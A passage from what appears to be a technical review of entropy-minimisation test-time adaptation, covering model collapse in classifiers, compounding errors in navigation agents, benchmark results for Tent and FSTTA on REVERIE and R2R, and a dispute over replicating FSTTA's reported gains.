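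This does not happen when the classes are far apart. If the logits were all near 4 or −4, a small shift towards "living room" would make the kitchen predictions less certain and move them closer to 0.82, the probability at which the push is strongest. The push from the kitchen predictions would then be stronger than the push from the living-room predictions, and would reverse the shift.

### A bias that exists before adaptation

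*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* presents evidence that this feedback causes collapse in real networks. Part of the study used images of breast tissue from five hospitals with different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. A network learned to separate normal tissue from tumour in images from one hospital, then adapted to images from another. The researchers recorded the share of images the network assigned to each class before and after minimising entropy. They did the same for ImageNet photographs with artificial fog.

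| Test images | Class | True share | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

In both collapses, the network already heavily favoured one class before any update, which the study attributes to the merging of clusters. At hospital 5, more than half of the tumour images were already in the region that the network labels normal. Tent keeps the classifier's boundary fixed and tightens the clusters, so it moved the remaining tumour images into that region too. In the other collapse, the fog may have made many photographs resemble geysers.

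At hospital 4, however, the same procedure reduced the bias, so a skew in the predictions does not always grow. Three cases are too few to establish how large a skew must be before it grows.

A remedy that acts directly on the bias provides stronger support. Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR) divides each image's entropy loss by the share of recent predictions that went to its predicted class. If the network labels 85% of images normal, each of those images has much less influence on the update than each image labelled tumour. With a ResNet50 network on the tissue images, accuracy averaged over pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. On some pairs, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while DSBR had no such failures.

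The gain was smaller elsewhere. Over four medical datasets, DSBR improved accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points with one type of network and 2.6 with another, and on brain scans the second type did slightly worse with DSBR than without adaptation. DSBR depends on a good estimate of how often the network predicts each class, which is hard to get from very small batches or from long runs of one class. It also gives every predicted class the same total weight, which suits a test set with equal numbers of normal and tumour images. But a navigation agent's options change as it moves, so DSBR would have no fixed list of classes to balance.

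### Larger logits and one dominant answer

Entropy can also fall when the logits grow. If an agent triples all its logits, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.64, but the ranking stays the same. Larger logits also make errors more persistent, because the entropy gradient fades near certainty and further updates on the same input barely change the prediction.

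In *ZeroSiam*, Chen and colleagues tracked this growth and measured how far a model's outputs point in one common direction. Even in a mild test, Tent drove the entropy to zero by enlarging the logits and aligning them all with one dominant answer. Their own method, which constrains the update, settled at a low but non-zero entropy, and its accuracy was still improving between the 250th and 750th batch, so the gain did not require zero entropy.

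A model with enlarged logits can still tell a kitchen from a living room. It loses this ability when its outputs all point the same way, which is called collapse. The entropy loss is then close to its minimum.

### Early gains and later collapse

A short test can miss collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple two-dimensional example with two clouds of points, one for each class. The shift rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. The model is a normalisation layer followed by a linear classifier, and Tent adapts only the layer's two scales, over 60,000 steps.

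The experiment used two levels of noise, with variances of 4 and 25 in the noisiest direction. At 4, the scales moved to values that gave high accuracy and stayed there. At 25, they passed through the accurate region and continued to one where both entropy and accuracy were low.

A prediction becomes confident when its point lies far from the decision boundary. Points can lie far from it because the classes differ or because noise spreads them widely. When the noise is strong enough, the model gains more confidence by relying on it than on the real difference between the classes. The loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

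To look for the same pattern in large networks, Press and colleagues built a test with 7.5 million images per run. One corruption slowly fades as another grows, and they chose the mixtures to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant. They counted a model as collapsed once it became less accurate than the unadapted one, a broader criterion than giving every input the same answer. The table compares the long test, at three levels of difficulty, with an older one of 750,000 images. ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain inputs and those whose predictions resemble earlier ones.

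| ResNet-50 accuracy | Older test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

ETA had the second-best result of all the methods on the older test but was almost useless on the medium and hard versions of the long one. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics without any entropy update was better than no adaptation throughout, which suggests that the parameter updates caused the failure. On separate corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or about 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen.

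Collapse is not inevitable, though. On CIFAR-10-C, with its small images and ten classes, Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images.

The two-dimensional example implied that the adapted parameters would keep growing, and Press and colleagues found this growth in every layer of a ResNet-50. But the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so an engineer monitoring parameter size would have been warned too late. For the same reason, Press and colleagues concluded that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

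### How the network's features move

*The Entropy Enigma* describes what changes inside the network between the early success and the later failure. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each of many corrupted ImageNet datasets. They limited the analysis to 16 broad classes, which cover about a fifth of the images, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too alike to form clear groups.

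They sorted the test images' features into 16 clusters and took two measurements. The silhouette score measures how much closer each image lies to its own cluster than to the neighbouring ones. Their "shift distance" measures how far the clusters lie from the average features of the classes on clean images. To compute it, they paired each cluster with a class to minimise the total distance.

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was declining, so tighter clusters do not prove that adaptation is working. While accuracy was improving, datasets whose score rose more also tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70.

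In the first phase, while accuracy was rising, the shift distance hardly changed and sometimes shrank. In the second phase it grew, and the datasets on which it grew most lost the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.79. The classifier at the end of the network was fitted to features from training, so even tight, well-separated clusters get the wrong labels once they have drifted far enough. The second phase began at different times for different datasets, so no fixed number of steps is safe for all of them.

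This account and the one from medical imaging describe different failures. In *The Entropy Enigma*, the clusters start out useful and drift after many updates, whereas at hospital 5 the classes had merged before the first update. Stopping the updates early could prevent the drift but would not separate the merged classes.

Measuring the shift distance requires clean reference images, which a deployed model usually lacks. Press and colleagues instead measured how much a model's answers changed during adaptation. They recorded its answers to 1,000 images, adapted it for 1,000 steps and counted how many answers had changed, giving more weight to those that had been confident at first. The more answers changed, the lower the original model's accuracy tended to be. Across 23 kinds of dataset, accuracy estimates based on this count were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points. They needed labelled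 images to convert the counts into accuracies, and the estimate applies to a dataset as a whole, so it cannot identify which answers are wrong.

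## Why errors build up in an agent that acts

A navigation agent that takes the wrong door sees a different room, and its next entropy update uses the predictions it makes there.

### One pass round the loop

Suppose the agent from the opening example has to reach the balcony from a landing with two doors, one to the balcony and one to the living room. It updates after every move, with a step of size 1 on the logits.

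1. The agent gives the living-room door a probability of 0.70 and the balcony door 0.30, so it enters the living room.
2. The entropy update raises the living-room door's probability, for the view from the landing, from 0.70 to 0.77.
3. The agent now sees a sofa and a television. It gives 0.50 to walking on towards a table, 0.30 to going back and 0.20 to stopping, and it walks on.
4. A second update raises "walk on" to 0.56 and lowers "go back" to 0.27.
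5. The agent stops at the table. Nobody tells it that it is in the wrong room, and it begins the next episode with the changed parameters.
6. The next instruction also leads across the landing to the balcony. The odds against the balcony door are now 10 to 3, where they had been 7 to 3.

The fourth step does damage that has no counterpart in image classification. Going back was the one move that could have saved the episode, and the update made it less likely. (The second update would also shift the probabilities on the landing, up or down, because all views share the same parameters.)

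Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *User-Feedback-Driven Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, describe the same loop, in which an early deviation changes what the agent observes and learning from those observations reinforces the error. They suggest that agents drift early because indoor scenes look alike and people describe places in different ways. They use the loop to motivate a method that relies on human feedback, but do not measure the loop separately.

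The loop can also help. If the agent had chosen the balcony door at 0.70, the same updates would have made it more decisive on a correct route.

### Position errors and parameter errors

In the example, the agent ends up in the wrong place, and its parameters now favour the wrong door. A frozen agent can have only the first problem, and an image classifier that adapts with Tent can have only the second.

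Position errors build up within an episode, and figures from Ko and colleagues suggest how large they get before any adaptation. In REVERIE's unseen buildings, DUET succeeded in 46.98% of episodes and came within 3 metres of the goal at some point in 51.07%. Passing the goal without stopping there therefore explains only about 4 percentage points of its failures, while in nearly half of all episodes it never came within 3 metres.

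Each new episode gives the agent a new starting point and instruction, which removes its position error. The parameters carry over to the next episode unless an engineer restores them, so parameter errors can build up over hundreds of episodes and eventually cause collapse.

How the two interact depends on when the agent updates. Ko and colleagues ran Tent on navigation agents with a single update at the end of each episode, so a bad update could affect only later episodes. Gao, Yao and Xu's fast-slow method also updates during an episode, so a bad update can affect the very next turn. An engineer could separate the effects by restoring the original parameters after every episode, since any remaining harm would come from updates within the episode.

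### The compounding-error result

Researchers had studied position errors in frozen agents long before test-time adaptation. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this differs from ordinary supervised learning because the learned policy influences its own future inputs. They showed that the resulting errors compound, and their bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows with the square of the number of steps.

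Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. An episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the agent departs from the expert's action with an average probability of ε. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the agent's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's.

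Until its first mistake, the agent faces the same situations as the expert. The chance that it makes any mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying T by Tε gives the bound T²ε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes really does grow this way. A model predicts a sequence, with each answer depending on the one before, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is

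T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With an error rate of 1% and 56 steps, the length of an average R2R-CE route, this comes to 11.4 mistakes. Separate predictions with the same error rate would produce 0.56 mistakes. The general bound is looser still, at 31.4.

The theorem assumes a fixed policy. Entropy updates change the policy as the agent acts, so ε can rise or fall from one episode to the next, and the bound applies only to each version of the agent separately.

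Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the performance gap between an imitator and its expert need grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The proof requires a deterministic expert, one policy for all steps, a class of policies that includes the expert's, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the same range, longer episodes did not put the imitator further behind the expert. But the guarantee depends on fitting the expert's actions, which an entropy update has no access to, so it does not cover an agent that adapts this way.

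Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous, as with the force of a motor. This can happen even in a system that damps out disturbances, if the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic and the demonstrations lack variety. In one simulated system built to be difficult, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy. The agents in R2R and REVERIE choose from a short list of places, where errors grow at most polynomially. Results from these benchmarks may therefore understate the problem for robots with continuous controls.

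### Six decisions and the chance to turn back

On a longer R2R route, an agent makes six decisions. If each has a 0.90 probability of being correct, regardless of the others, the agent gets all six right 0.90⁶ = 53% of the time. At 0.88, this falls to 46%. An update that lowers accuracy at each decision by two percentage points therefore lowers the success rate by about seven points.

Real decisions are not independent. A wrong turn can make the next choice harder, because the view no longer matches the instruction. The agent can also turn back, as DUET sometimes does. If it recovers from half of its mistakes, a decision accuracy of 0.90 leaves a 5% chance of an unrecovered mistake at each step, and the success rate over six steps rises to 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

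Entropy minimisation can also do harm by making an agent less likely to recover from its mistakes. Suppose an update leaves the agent's accuracy at each doorway on the right route at 0.90, but makes it so sure of its route that it recovers from only a quarter of its mistakes. Its success rate falls from 74% to 63%, and an engineer who checked only accuracy would miss the drop.

Ross and colleagues prove a version of the bound that accounts for recovery. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures errors in the situations the agent itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTε. In a building, a wrong turn may add two steps, one out and one back, so u is small. A premature stop ends the episode, so no later action can repair it.

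Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to lower the error rate in those situations. The learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. An agent that uses entropy minimisation also learns from situations its own moves produce, but it has no expert to label them.

### Entropy over a whole route

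So far the update has treated each step separately. An engineer might instead add up the entropies of all the steps in an episode and minimise the total. The usual way of doing this leaves out part of the gradient, because it ignores that an early action also determines which choices the agent faces later.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derived the missing part. An autoregressive model produces its output one piece at a time and uses each piece as input for the next, much as a navigation agent's action becomes part of its history. Write y for a complete sequence, π(y) for its probability, and Ĥ(y) for the sum of the step entropies along it. The gradient of the model's total entropy is

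∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)],

where E is the average over sequences drawn from the model. The second term sharpens each step along a given sequence. The first, called the policy-gradient term, makes sequences with high total entropy less probable and those with low total entropy more probable. Methods that only minimise the summed step entropies keep the second term and drop the first.

The two terms can have opposite effects. Suppose an agent gives a left door a probability of 0.6 and a right door 0.4. The left door leads to two exits that the agent considers equally likely, so the entropy there is 0.69. The right door leads to a single exit, so the entropy there is 0. Summing step entropies raises the left door's logit by 0.10 because that door is already the more likely choice. The policy-gradient term lowers it by 0.17 because going left leads to more uncertainty. The complete update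 therefore shifts probability towards the right door.

Neither direction depends on which door leads to the goal. The complete gradient pushes the agent towards routes on which its entropy tends to be low, and these may be the wrong routes. It can also push the agent to stop early, because a shorter route adds up entropy over fewer steps. Ko and colleagues average the entropy over the steps, which reduces the push to stop early.

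Huang and colleagues tested the derivation on Whisper, a speech recognition model, rather than on a robot. The unadapted model got an average of 22.53% of words wrong across ten kinds of background noise. Minimising step entropies along its single best transcription reduced this to 21.91%, and using the complete gradient reduced it to 20.77%. On Spanish-accented English, the step-entropy method raised the error rate from 18.31% to 19.47%, while the complete gradient lowered it to 17.57%.

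These tests are a poor guide to navigation for two reasons. Huang and colleagues restored the original parameters after every recording, so parameter errors could not build up. They also drew 16 transcriptions of each recording to estimate the gradient. With only one, the policy-gradient term became unstable and the complete method did worse than step entropies alone. To collect as many samples, a robot would have to walk 16 routes, or imagine them accurately, before each update.

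### Entropy as a warning of failure

If entropy rose whenever an agent went wrong, the agent could at least notice and stop updating. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *AdaNav* that entropy does rise with error. AdaNav lets a navigation agent write out its reasoning when it is uncertain. Its base agents are vision-language models that produce each action as text, so Ding and colleagues computed entropy over the words or word fragments the model might write.

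Ding and colleagues plotted this entropy step by step for successful and failed episodes. It stayed low in successful episodes and was higher in failed ones, especially in the later steps. Brief spikes occurred in both groups, so the history of entropy was a better sign of failure than a single uncertain step. Ding and colleagues call the association strong but present only the plot, without a correlation coefficient.

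Their trained agent provides only weak evidence that the signal is useful. It decides when to reason from the history of its entropy, the current view and the instruction, and 71% of its reasoning steps fell in episodes that the agent had failed without reasoning. But NaVid, one of the two base agents, fails 63% of the unseen episodes in R2R-CE, so reasoning at random moments would have produced a similar share, or a larger one if failed episodes last longer.

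Ko and colleagues show the opposite case. An appendix to their paper follows DUET through three REVERIE episodes in which it chose a wrong action with high confidence:

| Target | Step | Confidence in the wrong action | Final distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap in a bathroom with a dark green hand towel | 3 | 94.5% | 10.56 m |
| Blue pillow on a beige sofa | 2 | 85.4% | 10.69 m |
| Plant on a bathroom counter | 3 | 98.1% | 8.3 m |

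In the last episode DUET went to a different plant, above a toilet. All three errors come from the first attempt, before any adaptation, so entropy minimisation did not cause them. Ko and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

These cases are compatible with the AdaNav plot, which compares groups of episodes. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 episodes, and its entropy is high in 35 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Average entropy is then much higher in the failed episodes, and an alarm triggered by high entropy would be right 35 times out of 40. But it would miss the other 15 failures, so the agent would end in the wrong place in a quarter of the 60 episodes without an alarm.

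Both patterns could occur in one episode if an agent confidently takes a wrong turn and becomes uncertain only afterwards, when nothing it sees matches the instruction. This would fit the rise in entropy late in failed episodes, though Ding and colleagues did not test whether confident wrong turns came first. If this is what happens, an entropy update at those later steps would reduce the uncertainty that is the only sign the agent is lost.

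A lower threshold does not solve the problem. Ko and colleagues' agent asks for human feedback when its average entropy over an episode exceeds a threshold, for which they tried values from 0.1 to 0.3. If DUET had only one alternative at the step where it was 98.1% confident, the entropy there was 0.09, below all of these values. At 94.5% confidence it would have been 0.21, but the episode's average could still be below every threshold. With five other steps at 0.05, it would be 0.08. After adaptation with feedback, DUET chose the right action with 92.7% confidence and found the blue pillow. It had been more confident in the wrong action on the way to the tap, so any confidence cut-off that accepted the right action would also accept the wrong one. Ko and colleagues note that uncertainty alone can miss errors of this kind.

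### What could break the loop

The agent needs grounding to break the loop, and that grounding must arrive before an update strengthens the mistake or soon enough afterwards to reverse it. Possible sources of grounding differ in when they become available and how much information they provide.

Arrival is the most direct test of success, but the agent cannot tell from its own confidence whether it has arrived. DUET stopped at the wrong plant as if it had reached its goal. The agent needs outside confirmation, such as a marker on the door or a person waiting there. Even then, the result comes only at the end and does not show which turn was wrong.

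A collision signals immediately, without an observer, that a movement was impossible, which is useful in R2R-CE. But an agent can usually enter the wrong room without hitting anything, and in R2R and REVERIE agents never collide with anything.

A checker, such as a second model that scores how well the latest view fits the instruction, can give feedback at every step. Its value depends on how often it is right when the agent is wrong. If both models confuse the living room with the balcony, the checker will give the agent's error a high score.

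A person knows what the instruction meant, and can answer "yes" or "no" at the end of the episode to tell the agent whether to strengthen or weaken what it did. Yu and colleagues' simulated users also give the correct destination after a failure. The system then finds a path there on the agent's map and trains on each step. For the agent in the living room, the answer "the balcony" would supply a label for the choice on the landing, where the episode went wrong.

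## What entropy minimisation did in tests on navigation agents

Gao and colleagues tested entropy minimisation on navigation agents that had no grounding of this kind. They applied Tent, which adjusts a network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions, to the DUET agent on the REVERIE benchmark. According to the first version of their paper, *Test-time Adaptive Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023), no earlier method for this benchmark had adapted the agent at test time. The agent worked through the episodes one at a time, and Gao and colleagues averaged its scores over five runs, each in a different random order.

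### Tent on DUET

The results depend on how often Tent updates the model's parameters. With an interval of four, for example, it averages the entropy gradients from four steps and then updates the parameters once. The table gives results for REVERIE's unseen validation buildings. "Came close" is the percentage of episodes in which the agent was within 3 metres of the goal at any point.

| Tent updates | SR | SPL | Came close | Average path |
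|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.98 | 33.73 | 51.07 | 22.11 m |
| Every step | 46.87 | 31.90 | 49.43 | 24.05 m |
| Every 2 steps | 48.46 | 33.67 | 51.22 | 24.24 m |
| Every 3 steps | 48.60 | 34.65 | 52.28 | 22.52 m |
| Every 4 steps | 48.91 | 35.06 | 51.40 | 22.59 m |

Updating at every step lowered the success rate by only 0.11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues recorded 3,522 feedback requests on this split for a method that asks once per episode, so the fall amounts to about four episodes. Chance alone can produce a difference of that size. If an update changed the outcome of 200 episodes at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change would typically be about 14 episodes, or 0.4 points.

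SPL falls more, by 1.83 points, and the average path is almost 2 metres longer. Overconfidence alone would tend to shorten the path, because an agent surer of its route should turn back less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that updating during navigation moves the agent away from its usual behaviour and leads to more exploration or backtracking. The path lengths fit this explanation, but they don't measure how often the agent turned back.

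With an update every four steps, both scores rose above the unadapted agent's. The next table compares three schedules on each REVERIE split. Each cell gives the change in SR and then in SPL, in percentage points.

| Split | Every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen buildings | −1.02, −2.27 | −1.39, −2.41 | +0.76, +0.09 |
| Unseen, validation | −0.11, −1.83 | +1.48, −0.06 | +1.93, +1.33 |
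| Unseen, test | −1.95, −2.69 | −2.15, −2.17 | +0.63, +0.23 |

Updating at every step lowered SPL on all three splits, so chance is a less likely explanation. Halving the number of updates raised the success rate on one split but lowered it on the other two. Updating every four steps did not hurt results on any split, though most of the gains were below one point.

When Tent averages over four steps before each update, each gradient depends less on a single view, but the parameters also change a quarter as often. The benefit could therefore come from better updates or from less adaptation. Updating at every step with a quarter of the learning rate would help to separate these two explanations.

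### A stream of seen and unseen buildings

A deployed agent may move between familiar and unfamiliar places. To imitate this, Gao and colleagues combined REVERIE's seen and unseen validation episodes into one stream. On this stream, Tent lowered DUET's success rate from 57.49% to 54.86% and its SPL from 45.66% to 41.90%. Both losses were larger than those on either split alone.

One possible reason is the length of the stream, which gives harmful updates more time to build up. Another is the mixture of building types, because an update that suits one type may not suit the next. The experiment changed both conditions together, so it can't show which mattered.

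The unadapted score on the combined stream is also higher than expected. A frozen agent's success rate on two combined splits should be the average of its separate rates, weighted by the number of episodes. Wang and colleagues' counts imply 1,424 seen and 3,522 unseen episodes, so DUET should have scored about 54.1%, not 57.49%. The combined stream may have contained a different selection of episodes. This doesn't affect the comparison between Tent and the unadapted agent on the same stream, but it makes the comparison with the separate splits less reliable.

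### HAMT and other agents

The largest loss was in an agent other than DUET. Ko and colleagues also ran Tent on HAMT, which has a lower success rate than DUET, and on GOAT, which has a higher one. The table gives success rates on REVERIE.

| Agent and split | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| HAMT, seen | 43.29 | 43.43 |
| HAMT, unseen validation | 32.95 | 30.56 |
| HAMT, unseen test | 30.40 | 23.73 |
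| GOAT, seen | 80.74 | 80.74 |
| GOAT, unseen validation | 53.82 | 53.51 |
| GOAT, unseen test | 57.72 | 57.28 |

On the test split, HAMT lost more than a fifth of its successes with Tent. It came within 3 metres of the goal in 33.41% of episodes before adaptation and 25.06% with Tent, so it was reaching the right area less often, not just failing to stop there. Its successful routes became more direct, with SPL divided by SR rising from 0.88 to 0.92. An agent that stops too soon or explores too little would produce this pattern, which is the opposite of DUET's longer paths. But the ratio could also have risen because only the easier episodes still succeeded.

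Tent may have harmed HAMT more than the others for two reasons. HAMT starts with a lower success rate, so more of the predictions that Tent strengthens are likely to be wrong. It also chooses only among neighbouring points, whereas DUET can select any unvisited place on its map and so can recover more easily from a wrong turn. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Adaptation into Assets*, provide some support for the finding that HAMT is fragile. When they adapted HAMT with SAR, a more cautious entropy-minimisation method, its success rate on the test split fell from 30.40% to 25.86%. Their REVERIE figures for Tent are the same as those of Ko and colleagues, so they do not count as a second measurement. Ko and colleagues' own figures for Tent on DUET, including a validation score of 47.55%, match those Gao and colleagues had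 already published for a variant called "Tent-Stable".

Hu and colleagues also tested Tent on R2R and R2R-CE, where it made little difference. They used DUET and two other agents: BEVBert, which builds a top-down map of its surroundings, and ETPNav, which plans long routes in continuous environments. The figures are success rates in unseen buildings, rounded to whole percentages.

| Agent and benchmark | No adaptation | Tent |
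|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 72 | 72 |
| BEVBert, R2R | 75 | 74 |
| BEVBert, R2R-CE | 59 | 59 |
| ETPNav, R2R-CE | 57 | 57 |

The largest change was a gain. In the seen buildings of R2R-CE, Tent raised BEVBert's success rate from 68% to 70%.

### How FSTTA works

Gao and colleagues concluded that ordinary test-time adaptation suits navigation poorly. Frequent updates can change the parameters drastically, while occasional ones may leave the agent unable to keep up with its surroundings. Their own method, Fast-Slow Test-Time Adaptation (FSTTA), still minimises entropy but processes the updates in two phases. A fast phase runs during each episode:

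1. At each action, FSTTA computes the entropy gradient for the last four normalisation layers but does not apply it yet.
2. After three actions, it averages the three gradients and finds the directions in which they differ from one another.
3. It splits the average gradient into components along these directions, and shrinks the components on which the three gradients disagree.
4. It adjusts the learning rate according to how much the gradients vary compared with earlier ones.
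5. It updates the parameters and starts collecting the next three gradients.

Write ḡ for the average gradient, uₖ for the k-th direction and λₖ for the variance of the three gradients along it. The combined gradient is

∇ = Σₖ (1/λₖ)(ḡ · uₖ) uₖ.

FSTTA then rescales ∇ to the length of ḡ, so the weights 1/λₖ alter its direction but not its size.

Suppose a network has two parameters and the three gradients are (0.5, 2), (1, −1) and (1.5, 2). Their average is (1, 1), so ordinary averaging would change both parameters equally. The variance is 0.25 for the first parameter and 3 for the second. FSTTA therefore multiplies the first component by 4 and the second by 1/3, and after rescaling the gradient is (1.41, 0.12). Almost all the change is to the first parameter, for which the three gradients had the same sign and similar sizes.

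In the real network, each of the four layers works with 768 features, but three gradients can differ from their average in at most two independent directions. The variance is zero in all the other directions, so 1/λₖ is undefined there. Anyone who implements the method has to decide how to treat those directions, and different choices could give different updates.

FSTTA keeps the learning rate within 10% of its base value. It multiplies the base rate by 1.7 − |σ − σ̄|, restricted to between 0.9 and 1.1, where σ is the total variance of the current gradients and σ̄ is a running average of earlier values.

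The slow phase runs after every four episodes. FSTTA has by then stored the parameters from the end of each episode, as well as the parameters Θ₀ left by the previous slow update. It first computes a reference direction h, which is a weighted average of the differences between Θ₀ and the four later states. The most recent episode receives 90% of the weight. FSTTA then finds the axes along which the stored states varied most, points each axis the same way as h, and combines them into a vector v that gives the most weight to the axes with the most variation. The new parameters are

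Θ_new = Θ₀ − 0.001 · v.

The fast phase therefore favours directions in which the gradients vary little, while the slow phase favours directions in which the parameters vary a lot. Gao and colleagues reason that differences between gradients indicate unreliable updates. In the parameters, they take the main directions of change to reflect what the agent has learned and the minor ones to be often noise.

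The published equations also make v exactly as long as h. A slow update therefore moves the parameters away from Θ₀ by only a thousandth of the length of h, and discards nearly everything the fast updates did in the previous four episodes. REVERIE's unseen validation split has about 880 groups of four episodes, so even if every slow update pointed the same way, together they would move the parameters by less than the typical length of h. Under these equations, errors in the parameters can build up over four episodes but hardly any further.

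### What agreement among gradients can show

When the three gradients agree, similar parameter changes would lower the entropy at each of the three steps. Using the part they share helps remove the influence of one unusual view, such as an image with strong glare from a window. If the agent's leading guesses are mostly right, this shared part is a better guide than any single gradient.

Agreement between the gradients does not show that the agent's guesses are right. Each gradient depends on the agent's probabilities and on how its parameters affect them, and neither contains the location of the goal. Suppose the agent looking for the balcony has entered the living room and prefers to walk further in at three successive steps. The views are similar and the instruction is the same, so the three gradients are likely to agree. FSTTA would then apply the full update and strengthen the mistake.

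Now suppose the agent prefers to walk further in at two of the steps but to go back at the third. The gradients differ, and FSTTA reduces any change along the direction in which they differ. This weakens the influence of both the two wrong preferences and the right one. FSTTA can't tell which preference is right, so when the gradients differ, it can only change the agent less.

The three gradients come from one network following one instruction through neighbouring views, so a single error in interpreting the instruction can affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

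### The gains that Gao and colleagues reported

With FSTTA, DUET's reported success rate in REVERIE's unseen validation buildings rose from 46.98% to 54.15%, and its SPL from 33.73% to 36.41%. Gao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| DUET without adaptation | 46.98 | 33.73 |
| Tent, one update every 3 steps | 48.60 | 34.65 |
| With the gradients split by direction | 49.74 | 34.91 |
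| With the adjusted learning rate | 49.82 | 35.34 |
| With the slow phase (full FSTTA) | 54.15 | 36.41 |

Splitting the gradients added 1.14 points to the success rate, and adjusting the learning rate added 0.08. The slow phase added 4.33, more than all the earlier steps combined. Most of the reported gain therefore has little to do with whether gradients agree, because it comes from a step that, judging by the published equations, mainly restores earlier parameters.

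The gain was much smaller on other data. On REVERIE's test split, FSTTA raised DUET's success rate by 0.89 points, to 53.40%, while Tent with an update every four steps reached 53.14%. FSTTA raised DUET from 72% to 75% in R2R's unseen buildings and from 46% to 48% in those of R2R-CE. An agent that Gao and colleagues call HM3D gained 1.13 points on REVERIE's unseen validation split and 3.31 on its test split. On the combined stream of seen and unseen buildings, FSTTA raised DUET from 57.49% to 60.23%, whereas Tent had lowered it.

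Gao and colleagues also checked whether a long run in unseen buildings made the agent forget what it had learned in training. They adapted DUET with FSTTA on the unseen episodes, then switched adaptation off and tested the agent in the seen buildings. Its success rate was 71.78%, practically the same as before the run. They read this as evidence against forgetting, but the same result would be expected if the slow phase kept returning the parameters almost to their starting values. When they left FSTTA on in the seen buildings, the agent reached 74.12% after the unseen episodes and 75.48% without them, so the earlier run had slightly reduced the benefit.

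### The replication dispute

Other researchers have not reproduced the largest gain. Ko and colleagues re-implemented FSTTA, citing a reported problem in the public code. On REVERIE's unseen validation split, their success rates with FSTTA are 32.89% for HAMT and 53.79% for GOAT, within 0.1 points of the unadapted agents. For DUET, they and Hu and colleagues both give 54.15%. Ko and colleagues' DUET results match Gao and colleagues' on every metric and split, so they appear to be the published figures and not a new run.

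A further experiment by Ko and colleagues casts doubt on it. After DUET's uncertain episodes, they provided feedback on whether it had succeeded, and had FSTTA lower the entropy after successes and raise it after failures. The success rate was 46.95%, about 7 points below the published result without feedback and almost the same as the unadapted agent's. Ko and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the feedback and the way FSTTA alters gradients. A simpler possibility is that their implementation barely changed the agent's behaviour, with or without feedback.

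Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the official code and averaging the results over three random episode orders. The table compares their success rates with the original ones, before and after adaptation. Every row except the first is for unseen validation buildings.

| Agent and benchmark | Gao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DUET, REVERIE seen | 71.75 → 75.48 | 71.75 → 71.68 |
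| DUET, REVERIE unseen | 46.98 → 54.15 | 46.98 → 46.86 |
| DUET, R2R | 72 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
| BEVBert, R2R-CE | 59 → 60 | 58 → 59 |

The two groups agree on BEVBert, where the effect is small, and disagree on DUET. The 7.29-point gap on REVERIE's unseen split is about 257 episodes, which is too large to be explained by averaging over three orders instead of five.

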